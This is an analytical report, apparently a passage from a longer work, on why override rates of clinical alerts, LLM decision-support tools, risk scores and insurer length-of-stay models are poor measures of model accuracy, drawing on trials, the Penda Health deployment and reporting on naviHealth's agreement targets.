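A more visible warning should lower *a*, because fewer clinicians will miss a correct alert. It may also lower *b*, because wrong alerts become more visible too. Marking alerts by severity does not prevent this, because severity describes how bad the harm could be, not whether the hazard applies to the patient.

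Researchers had tested only 12 of the 75 factors by changing something and measuring the result, and some changed several things at once. One hospital redesigned the display, sorted alerts by severity and tailored them. Acceptance then quadrupled at the prescribing stage but rose by only 16 percent at the stage when staff gave the drug. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, or how much of the improvement came from removing bad alerts.

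The effects do not always go in the expected direction either. In a randomized trial of 2,140 interaction alerts, doctors accepted fewer when the alert displayed potassium levels associated with hyperkalemia, a dangerous excess of potassium in the blood, even though a high reading would normally make a warning more relevant. The number of alerts had contradictory effects across studies, so the 30 percent figure from New York is a poor guide to other hospitals.

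### Making an override harder

A hospital can also lower the override rate by making overrides harder. The strongest way to do this is with a hard stop. Hussain and colleagues left hard stops out of their comparison because they wanted to know how prescribers respond when free to choose.

The randomized warfarin trial mentioned earlier, which Strom and colleagues published in 2010, shows how much this freedom matters. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia either to standard practice or to a "near hard stop" alert for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Prescribers can override a near hard stop only by taking extra steps, usually a call to the pharmacy.

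Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering within ten minutes, to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the standard-practice group. Counting every other response as an override gives override rates of 42.8 and 86.5 percent. These rates are approximate because clinicians in the standard-practice group may not have received the warning in a comparable form.

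The same pair of drugs triggered the alert in both groups, and random assignment should have made the patients similar. The difference of almost 44 percentage points therefore provides very little information about accuracy. Someone who read the override rate as an error rate would conclude that the rule was wrong about 43 percent of the time for one group of clinicians and 87 percent for the other.

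The near hard stop probably worked mainly through *a*, since the interaction is real for most patients who take both drugs. Some of these patients still need both drugs, so fewer overrides of correct alerts are not necessarily an improvement.

According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board stopped the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had their treatment delayed, although none came to harm. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. At the standard group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the near hard stop produced roughly 85 additional desired responses. A count of overrides would show those responses as a success but would not include the delays.

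Users may also accept hard stops more readily when the stops are rare. According to TechTarget, *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies in which users accepted hard stops well. Researchers in one of the studies attributed this to how seldom the hard stops appeared, so a hospital that added many more could not count on the same reaction.

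### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It makes the override rate look better because clinicians accept wrong alerts, which lowers *b*. Alert fatigue instead raises *a*, because clinicians dismiss correct alerts.

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Doctors at first override four of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, so the override rate is 22 percent and they follow two wrong recommendations. A year later the model has not changed, but the doctors trust it more and override only two right recommendations and four wrong ones. The override rate has fallen to 6 percent, but they now follow 16 wrong recommendations.

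Reviewers saw few cases of doctors being misled in the sample of rule-based alerts from Samsung's emergency department. Doctors who dismiss nearly every alert are unlikely to be misled by many. Advice from a language model may be different, because it can come with a fluent explanation that makes an error sound reasonable.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this risk, run in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions that the researchers had altered to include clinically significant errors.

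Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on a combined measure of diagnostic reasoning. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, including most in each group. Because physicians kept consulting it despite the bad advice, a hospital that tracked only how often they used the tool would have had little sign of the problem.

The size of the automation bias is harder to establish. The trial compared wrong advice with good advice and had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference in scores may come from good advice helping one group rather than wrong advice misleading the other. The cases were also fictitious, and physicians might check a suggestion more carefully if a real patient's treatment depended on it.

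A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a two-part prompt meant to help physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. The trial involved six cases and 72 physicians with AI training. Three of the recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors, so the error rate is 50 percent for every physician who consults all six. A physician who followed them all would have an override rate of zero. Rejecting only the three wrong recommendations would give a rate of 50 percent, and so would rejecting only the three correct ones.

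A larger experiment suggests that susceptibility depends on the user. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its reasoning in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, the explanations improved their diagnostic accuracy by about 13 percent.

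The explanations therefore lowered both *a* and *b* for laypeople. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training. If a hospital extended such a tool from specialists to less experienced staff, its override rate could fall simply because the new users were easier to persuade.

### Reading a change in the rate

The influences described above, and pressure from managers to agree with a model, can cancel out the effect of a change in accuracy on the override rate or produce the same effect on their own. The table starts with the example hospital and shows four possible outcomes for its next 100 alerts.

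| What changed | Correct alerts (p) | Correct alerts overridden (a) | Wrong alerts overridden (b) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 (50%) | 76 of 80 (95%) | 86% |
| Alerts improve, doctors respond as before | 40 | 20 (50%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 77% |
| Alerts stay the same, doctors accept more of them | 20 | 9 (45%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 77% |
| Alerts get worse, doctors accept more wrong ones | 10 | 5 (50%) | 72 of 90 (80%) | 77% |
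| Alerts improve, doctors override more correct ones | 40 | 29 (72.5%) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 86% |

The override rate falls by nine points in every row but the last, whether the share of correct alerts doubles, stays the same or halves. In the last row, that share doubles and the override rate does not change. A rise is just as ambiguous, since it could come from worse alerts, tired doctors or a screen that makes alerts easier to dismiss.

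A change in the override rate measures a change in accuracy only if *a* and *b* are known to have stayed the same. If they stayed at 50 and 95 percent, for example, a nine-point fall would mean that the share of correct alerts had risen by 20 points. But when a hospital updates its software, it often also changes the screen and the number of alerts, as the Brigham did in 2015, and both changes are likely to affect how doctors respond. The rise at Samsung after 12 months is a reason not to assume that their behavior is stable even without an update.

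## Overrides of predictive models whose errors could be checked

In a few deployments of predictive models, researchers could tell when the model was wrong without relying on users' responses. They could then compare *a*, the override rate when the model is right, with *b*, the rate when it is wrong. The more *b* exceeds *a*, the more strongly an override suggests an error.

The two deployments from 2016 used statistical risk scores. Those from 2024 and 2025 used a large language model to check clinicians' notes.

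### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing a risk score to the workers who answer its child maltreatment hotline. For each call, a worker decides whether to *screen in* the case (send it for investigation) or screen it out. Two models produce the score from county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioral health. One estimates the chance that the child will be placed outside the home, and the other the chance of another call about the child. The tool converts each estimate to a number from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest number for any child in the case.

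If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can override this label and screen the call out, but only with a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a technical fault that made some of these scores wrong. Live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the true value, so the tool calculated scores from false inputs. The researchers later recalculated the inputs from stored records to find the score each worker should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were the same or close. The recalculation is imperfect because some records had since changed for ordinary reasons, such as a different adult being named as the perpetrator.

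The researchers studied calls up to December 2017 and left out those where workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse. Workers screened in 66 percent of the calls labeled mandatory, for an override rate of 34 percent. They screened in 57 percent of the calls whose mandatory label was wrong, so *b*, the override rate for wrong labels, was 43 percent. Workers who followed the tool blindly, as in automation bias, would have screened in calls with right and wrong labels equally often.

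Dividing 43 by 34 gives about 1.26, so an overridden label was about a quarter more likely to be wrong than the average label. If 20 percent of all labels were wrong, for example, about 25 percent of the overridden ones were. As long as at least half of the labels were right, *b* exceeded *a* by between 9 and 18 percentage points. The gap is real, but so small that the correction formula gives unstable estimates of accuracy.

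Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. An override log would not include these decisions, because scores in that range carry no mandatory label for a worker to override. When the displayed score was too high, workers showed a similarly clear pattern only in the highest range.

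The workers may not have noticed any errors in the scores. They had heard the caller and could look up the correct records, so a worker who ignored the score would also have screened in more of the truly high-risk calls. The scores did have some influence, though. Among calls whose recalculated score was in the mandatory range, workers screened in 58 percent before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards. The workers had also learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

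"Wrong" in this study means that the displayed score differed from the properly calculated one. A properly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and checking that requires knowing what happened to the child. The researchers knew only whether a social worker opened a case after an investigation. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers had chosen well.

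Nobody investigated the calls that the workers screened out, so no such result exists for them. These include every call with an overridden mandatory label. The study therefore can't show whether those overrides left children in danger, or how often the model's predictions were wrong. Opening a case is also an official's decision and an imperfect measure of harm to a child.

### Judges who depart from a pretrial recommendation

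Courts face the same problem of missing outcomes. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. If the judge releases a defendant against the recommendation, the court can see whether the defendant does miss a court date or get arrested, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether either would have happened.

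In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) developed quasi-experimental methods to deal with this gap. They applied the methods to judges' decisions in one US city from October 2016 onwards, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Quasi-experimental methods for this problem generally use differences between judges who hear similar cases. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, of whom 6 miss court, and the more lenient one releases 90, of whom 15 miss court. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have, her 30 extra releases led to 9 more defendants missing court, so about 30 percent of the defendants whom only the strict judge would detain would miss court if released. This estimate covers 30 of the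 40 defendants the strict judge detained. Neither judge would release the other ten, so estimating their rate requires extrapolating beyond the data.

Angelova and colleagues also estimated outcomes for the detained defendants, then compared each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have done. They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most overrode it no better than at random. In the 2023 version of the study, they add that the other 10 percent improved on the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. They report suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

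So for most of these judges, *a* and *b* were roughly equal, and an override gave no information about whether the algorithm was wrong. For about one judge in ten, an override was a useful sign of whether it was. A citywide override rate combines both groups, and a judge's own rate doesn't show which group she belongs to.

A judge's overrides can be informative even when she does worse than the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases and a judge overrides it in 20. If she chooses at random, her overrides will correct about 4 mistakes and reverse about 16 correct recommendations, leaving her right in 68 cases. If she catches mistakes at twice the chance rate, she corrects 8 and reverses 12 correct recommendations, leaving her right in 76. Her overrides then contain information about where the algorithm fails, but she would still have done better to follow it every time.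 To beat it, she needs more than half of her overrides to fall on its mistakes.

An analyst could still use such a judge's overrides to decide which recommendations to check first, even though the judge herself should override less.

The judges' results fit a wider pattern. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a count of 53 articles that compared people alone, an algorithm alone and people assisted by the algorithm. The assisted people did best in only 16.

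Agreement with an algorithm can be as hard to interpret as an override. Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, possibly because a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision goes wrong.

### Unresolved warnings in Nairobi clinics

A more recent deployment tested a language model on ordinary patient visits at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics are staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult tool, which sends the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model as the clinician completes each part. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern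 that the clinician may open and read, or red for a safety-critical concern, which opens a box she must acknowledge. After a red output, she can leave her decision unchanged or revise it, and the model checks the notes again if she revises it.

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last output on any part of the visit was red. This resembles an override rate, but its denominator is all visits, including those with no warning. Penda also inferred the clinician's response from the state of the notes. As Korom and colleagues acknowledge, a visit could end in red because the clinician never saw the warning, did not read it or chose to reject it.

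The study had an unusually good baseline for interpreting this rate. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, the model ran in "shadow mode", checking the notes and logging its outputs but displaying nothing. The log therefore shows how many warnings go unresolved when clinicians don't see them.

At first, between 35 and 40 percent of visits ended in red in both groups, so displaying the warnings had made little difference. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool but was still about 40 percent among those without it. Because the rate hardly changed among clinicians without the tool, an improvement in the tool's accuracy cannot explain the fall among those who had it. Meanwhile, Penda had made the software faster and more reliable, coached clinicians, and praised those who used the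 tool well.

It had also sent each clinician who had the tool their left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Some were surprised at how they compared. The ranking was based on how often clinicians left a warning unresolved, whether or not the warning was right.

The lowest tenth of clinicians reached a rate of zero, which is reassuring only if every red warning justified a change in treatment. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after she noted that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. She might have had to change a treatment she had good reason to choose in order to clear the warning.

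Some warnings also cleared without anyone reading them. In the shadow group, 45 to 50 percent of visits began with a red output and about 40 percent ended with one, presumably because clinicians added missing details during the visit. Counting every cleared warning as an acceptance would attribute those changes to the tool.

### What independent physicians found

To measure errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know the tool existed or which group a visit came from. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 meant to indicate a clinically meaningful error. The table shows how often they found such an error, by the color of the model's last output for that part of the visit.

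| Model's last output | Error in history-taking | Error in tests ordered | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

These are errors by the clinicians. Judging by the physicians' ratings, a manager who counted every unresolved red warning about treatment as a mistake by the model would have been wrong about two times in three. This assumes that the physicians had in mind the problem that the model flagged, which the ratings do not establish. For warnings about tests, color did not indicate whether there was an error.

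The table also allows a rough estimate of how many errors the model missed. The published confidence intervals imply that, for treatment, about 550 of the rated visits ended in red, 1,800 in yellow and 500 in green. Physicians would then have found treatment errors in about 1,500 visits, and only about 375 of those visits ended in red. For detecting treatment errors left in the final notes, a red output had a positive predictive value of 68 percent and a sensitivity of about 25 percent. Flagging visits at random would have given a positive predictive value above 50 percent, because physicians found a treatment error in more than half of all these visits.

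The table is better evidence about the warnings than about clinicians' reasons for leaving them unresolved, because it combines both groups. The left-in-red rate was about twice as high in the shadow group, so probably more than half of the visits that ended in red came from clinicians who had seen no warning.

Pairs of physicians also agreed poorly on whether a visit contained an error. Kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests, well below the values in most of the medication alert reviews. If their disagreements were mostly random, they would make the difference between red and green look smaller in the table than it really is.

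After the first month, the physicians found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in visits by clinicians with the tool than in those of the shadow group. Treatment errors occurred in about 49 percent of visits with the tool, compared with about 57 percent in the shadow group. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool left half as many visits in red as the shadow group did, so the left-in-red rate made the improvement look much larger than it was.

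Even the smaller improvement may partly reflect better notes, because the physicians judged only the documentation and clinicians with the tool wrote more of it. At the end of the study, their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, against 490 for the other group. Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. On follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the tool group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

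An infant who died had visited a clinic early in the rollout with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The model produced several red warnings that recommended oxygen and a new check of the child's breathing. These warnings were apparently right, but they were left unresolved. The software did not yet record acknowledgments and did not display red warnings reliably, so it is unclear from the log whether the clinician saw the warnings or whether anyone decided against them.

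### Harmful advice and helpful advice

Two 2026 papers compare the quality of the model's advice at Penda with how clinicians responded to it. The first, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), covers an earlier version of AI Consult that clinicians had to request by pressing a button. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024.

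The panel judged that the advice contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, or 7.8 percent. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 917 visits, or 62 percent, but many of those notes needed no change, so 62 percent is a poor estimate of how often clinicians rejected advice. Counting every unchanged note as an override, and every override as an error, would overstate the rate of harmful advice about eightfold.

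Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 visits, or 58 percent. They made much less use of advice that would have made a patient safer. In 118 visits, the tool fully or partly removed a risk in the clinician's original notes, but in another 362 the clinician went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance. By these counts, clinicians acted on about 25 percent of the helpful advice. (The paper gives 22 percent, apparently with a slightly different denominator.)

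In the equation, *a* was about 75 percent and *b* about 42 percent, so clinicians were more likely to override helpful advice than harmful advice. Overrides were still informative, and the correction formula could in principle work with *b* below *a*. But someone who assumed that more overrides meant worse advice would have the relationship backwards.

Much of this contrast may come from how the reviewers had to count. Suppose a clinician has prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and changes nothing after seeing the model's advice. She has ignored helpful advice if it was against the antibiotic, but if it supported the antibiotic, she seems to have followed harmful advice because that advice appears in her final notes.

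A later audit of the 37 most serious cases suggests that this happened often. In most of them, the model failed to correct an error, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes, and proposed nothing harmful itself. Many of the cases were also judgment calls, and one reviewer contributed ten of the 37. The audit did not cover the other 78 harmful recommendations, which were less serious. Clinicians who tend to keep their first plan would produce much of this pattern even if they were not drawn to bad advice.

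The study is therefore better evidence that clinicians left many sound recommendations unused than that they prefer harmful advice, which it supports only weakly. The researchers suggest that clinicians lost some trust in the tool after it recommended tests or drugs their clinics did not have, which would have made them override good advice more often too.

### A thousand red alerts

The second paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomized trial of the newer, automatic version at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with the tool and 51 without it. Unlike in the earlier rollout, clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the advice.

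A panel of six Kenyan family physicians conducted the expert review, which included 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The override rate is 23.2 percent if only the 232 count and 80.5 percent if partial responses count too. Neither rate is close to the share of alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice, which was 4.2 percent, or 8.2 percent with the neutral ratings included. However, an incorrect alert can still give appropriate advice. For example, a suggestion to recheck a patient's temperature could be safe even if nothing was wrong with the patient.

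The totals also limit how well overrides could have identified bad advice. Even if all 82 alerts with neutral or worse advice were among the 232 that clinicians did not follow, the other 150 overrides, or 65 percent, went against advice that the panel approved. At best, an override raised the chance that the advice was neutral or worse from about 8 to 35 percent, which would make overrides quite useful for choosing cases to review. At worst, clinicians followed all the bad advice and overrode only good advice. In either case, most overrides did not correspond to model errors, and clinicians rejected between 16 and 25 percent of the good advice outright.

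The panel judged the clinicians' responses harshly, finding only 284 of the 1,000 decisions clinically justified. Clinicians completely ignored the advice in just 232 cases, so they followed it at least partly in 484 or more of the 716 unjustified decisions. If the panel accepted every decision that fully followed the advice, it must have rejected 89 percent of the rest. The physicians had to read the advice to rate it, and reading a sensible recommendation may have made them less tolerant of a clinician who did something else.

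Patient outcomes do not show whether the panel was right. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the tool group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is consistent with either a modest benefit or no effect. The trial compared clinicians with and without the tool. Testing whether overrides harmed patients would require comparing similar patients whose clinicians followed or ignored the same kind of alert.

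## When organizations set targets for agreement with a model

Penda Health ranked its clinicians by how often they left a warning unresolved, but it didn't limit how often they could do so. Some organizations do set an *agreement target*, which limits how often, or how far, staff may depart from a model's output. If managers enforce the target, the override rate mostly measures how well staff comply with it, and can stay low even when the model is often wrong.

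One detailed public account of such a target concerns naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for American health insurers. Its model, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

### What nH Predict estimated

Medicare is the US public insurance program for older people and some disabled people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with public money. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover the same services, but they can review whether a patient still qualifies and stop paying if they decide she doesn't.

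Many insurers hired naviHealth to do these reviews. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the company Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict in 2023 for the health news outlet STAT. The model estimates a patient's length of stay and target discharge date from the records of similar patients in a database of six million, matched by diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a judge found that the insurer owed her for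 over three weeks of further treatment.

An error is harder to define for this model than for a drug alert. An estimate based on similar patients is roughly an average, so some people will need longer even if the model works as designed. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that the length of past stays also reflects family support, the patient's home and what the patient could afford. A model could therefore predict very well when similar patients left and still be wrong about when this patient is ready to leave.

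NaviHealth has published no study of the model's real-world performance, so there is no public error rate. Comparing projected and actual stays would not supply one either. If payment stops on the projected date, many patients will leave around then whether or not they have recovered, which will make the projection look accurate.

### The targets for 2022 and 2023

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. The company calculated the figure across patients, so if the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

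The target therefore limited net extra days, not the number of overrides. One patient who stayed a day longer than projected would use up the allowance for ten patients. But if five of the ten stayed six days longer than projected and five left six days early, the variance would be zero, even though the case manager had departed from the projection for all ten.

The 2023 figure also included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient's relapse could therefore help a case manager meet the target. If a patient with a ten-day projection went back to the hospital after three days, the other patients could stay a combined seven days longer.

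The allowance was small compared with the needs of a single sick patient. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If the model projected 17 days for each, or 459 days in total, the 27 patients would share about 14 extra days under the 3 percent target and fewer than 5 under the 1 percent target. A nursing-home association told a Senate subcommittee about a patient whom the model expected to leave after 13.2 days but who was prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Covering those extra days would use more than three times the 1 percent allowance unless other patients left early.

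Chance alone would often push a case manager over the limit. Suppose the model is right on average, but each patient's real need typically differs from the projection by 8 days in either direction. Across 27 patients, these differences would partly cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 42 days between the total need and the projected total, or 9 percent of the projection. Even if every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, the case manager would exceed a 1 percent limit almost half the time. Over a year with about 580 patients, she would still exceed it about 30 percent of the time.

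A naviHealth spokesperson said the company based the 1 percent figure on company-wide data. At that scale, most chance variation would cancel out, and a persistent gap between actual and projected stays would make it reasonable to ask whether the stays were too long or the projections too short. But the document Ross and Herman describe listed the target among an individual case manager's performance goals.

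### Documents, accounts and allegations

Internal documents show that naviHealth had the target and that managers tracked staff against it month by month. In one training document, case managers were told how to respond when a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to point out that the projection drew on similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said that this was meant to elicit evidence from the nursing home.

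Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Two of the three people interviewed for that article were anonymous. The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her case doesn't show how much the target contributed to her firing. Several former employees said the model was helpful and objected only to how managers applied it.

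The company denies that it used the tool to refuse care. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* said the tool is a guide that helps providers and families understand what care a patient may need, and that naviHealth does not use it to make coverage determinations. UnitedHealth told STAT that medical directors decide when to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. It also said that it considers many factors when evaluating staff, and that it would not judge an employee on the target alone or apply the target to an individual patient's care.

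The former employees agreed that a physician made the final decision. Case managers ran the model, gathered the records, and chose whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. The target can still do harm, because a case manager worried about her numbers may recommend a denial she would otherwise have opposed, and the physician starts from her recommendation. In 2021, a supervisor told staff that one physician reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. A senior manager later said the company was unaware of complaints about this and that it trains reviewers to read the whole file.

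The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), from a lawsuit by patients' families, alleges that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the model. It adds little independent support because it cites STAT's reporting as its source for both the discipline and the 1 percent target.

### What a ceiling does to the override rate

A limit on the number of overrides is simpler to analyze than a limit on days. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and staff override 14 of the wrong outputs and 4 of the right ones. The override rate is 18 percent. Staff leave 6 wrong outputs in place and replace 4 right ones with mistakes, so 10 of the 100 final decisions are wrong.

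Now suppose management allows overrides in only 1 percent of cases, so staff can override one of the 100 outputs. Even if the output they override is wrong, the other 19 wrong outputs stand.

| Model's wrong outputs | Limit on overrides | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | none | 14 | 4 | 18% | 10 |
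| 20 of 100 | 1% | at most 1 | 0 | 1% | at least 19 |
| 40 of 100 | none | 28 | 3 | 31% | 15 |
| 40 of 100 | 1% | at most 1 | 0 | 1% | at least 39 |

The last two rows show what happens if the model's errors double. Without a limit, the override rate would rise from 18 to 31 percent if staff still overrode 70 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of right ones. A manager could not be sure of the cause, but she would have a reason to investigate. With the limit, the reported rate stays at 1 percent, while wrong final decisions rise from at least 19 to at least 39.

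In the earlier equation, *b* is the override rate among wrong outputs. It normally depends on how often staff notice errors and act on them. Under the limit, it can't exceed 5 percent when 20 outputs are wrong, or 2.5 percent when 40 are. As the model makes more errors, the limit lets staff correct a smaller share of them.

The same happens with days. If the model projects a total of 100 days of care for ten patients who need 120, a 1 percent target allows 101, and the patients go without 19 days they need. If they need 140, they go without 39. In both cases the variance is 1 percent, and a report to management would show that staff had met the target.

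NaviHealth's target was a goal rather than a hard limit, so the variance could still change. One internal presentation showed case managers meeting the target early in 2023 and drifting above it in the summer. Appeals added tens of thousands of days to stays in the first several months of that year. A rise in the variance could reflect worse projections, sicker patients or more appeals. Ross and Herman report that supervisors asked case managers to find out why patients were appealing.

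### When a mistaken override costs more than a mistaken agreement

Managers can discourage overrides without setting a numerical target. McLaughlin and Spiess model a decision-maker for whom a mistake is worse if she overrode the algorithm's recommendation than if she followed it. The added harm to her might come from the organization, for instance through an audit, or from her own feeling that the recommendation was the safe choice. They describe her as having *recommendation-dependent preferences*.

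Suppose a case manager thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the model has projected too short a stay. If the penalty for a mistake is 1 unit either way, her expected penalty is 0.6 for following the model and 0.4 for departing from it, so she should depart. If the penalty for wrongly departing is 3 units instead, her expected penalty for departing is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. She will now follow the model even though she thinks it is probably wrong, and will depart from it only if she is more than 75 percent sure that it is wrong.

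The recommendation in this example changes her decision without giving her any new information about the patient. As one remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess discuss an algorithm that withholds its recommendation in some cases, so that the decision-maker has nothing to depart from. Recommendation-dependent preferences could also explain Albright's finding about lenient bail recommendations.

The pressure that naviHealth's former employees describe was stronger in one respect than the pressure in the model. In the model, a person who departs from the recommendation and turns out to be right receives no extra penalty. The employees said that extra days counted against them even when the patient qualified for those days. If every departure carries a penalty of 1 unit, right or wrong, and a mistake also carries a penalty of 1 unit, then a case manager who is certain that the recommendation is wrong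 gains nothing by departing from it. If the penalty for departing is larger than the penalty for a mistake, she will never depart.

Penalties for mistaken overrides can also raise the share of overrides that reviewers judge to be right, because staff will override the model only when they are very sure. A manager who sees few overrides, nearly all of them justified, may conclude that the model is accurate and the staff careful. But neither the override rate nor the share judged right includes the errors that staff suspected but did not override.

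### Approval requirements and caps on the share of overrides

Other organizations require approval for overrides instead of counting days. Allegheny County requires it when hotline workers want to override a mandatory label, and some hospitals require nurses to get a doctor's approval before they go against an alert.

An approval requirement makes overrides harder, but a supervisor still considers the reason for each one. If the model gets worse, staff can bring her more cases, so requests can rise with the number of errors. Allegheny workers still overrode 34 percent of mandatory labels. But if the supervisor has a target of her own, or if staff expect her to refuse, an approval requirement can work like a cap on overrides.

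Agencies that use risk instruments in criminal and juvenile justice are sometimes advised to keep overrides below a fixed share of cases. Such a cap is usually much looser than 1 percent, but it also leaves errors uncorrected if the model's error rate exceeds it. If the cap is 10 percent and the model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, at least 10 wrong outputs stand even if every override is correct. A cap also ignores the reasons for overrides, so an officer who has used up her share can't make even a well-founded one.

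An agency could instead use the same number to trigger a review. If overrides rose above 10 percent, it would examine a sample of cases to see whether the instrument or the staff had changed, and staff could keep overriding in the meantime.

### The case for limiting overrides

Organizations have good reasons to restrain overrides. People override recommendations carelessly, out of prejudice, or because one memorable case has made them too cautious. If two nursing-home patients have the same condition, the length of their stays should not depend on which case manager they have. Nursing homes also have financial interests, and Ross and Herman note that for decades some kept patients as long as possible and billed Medicare for unnecessary care. One former case manager supported nH Predict because it was meant to send patients home sooner, and most patients want to be at home, where their risk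 of infection is lower.

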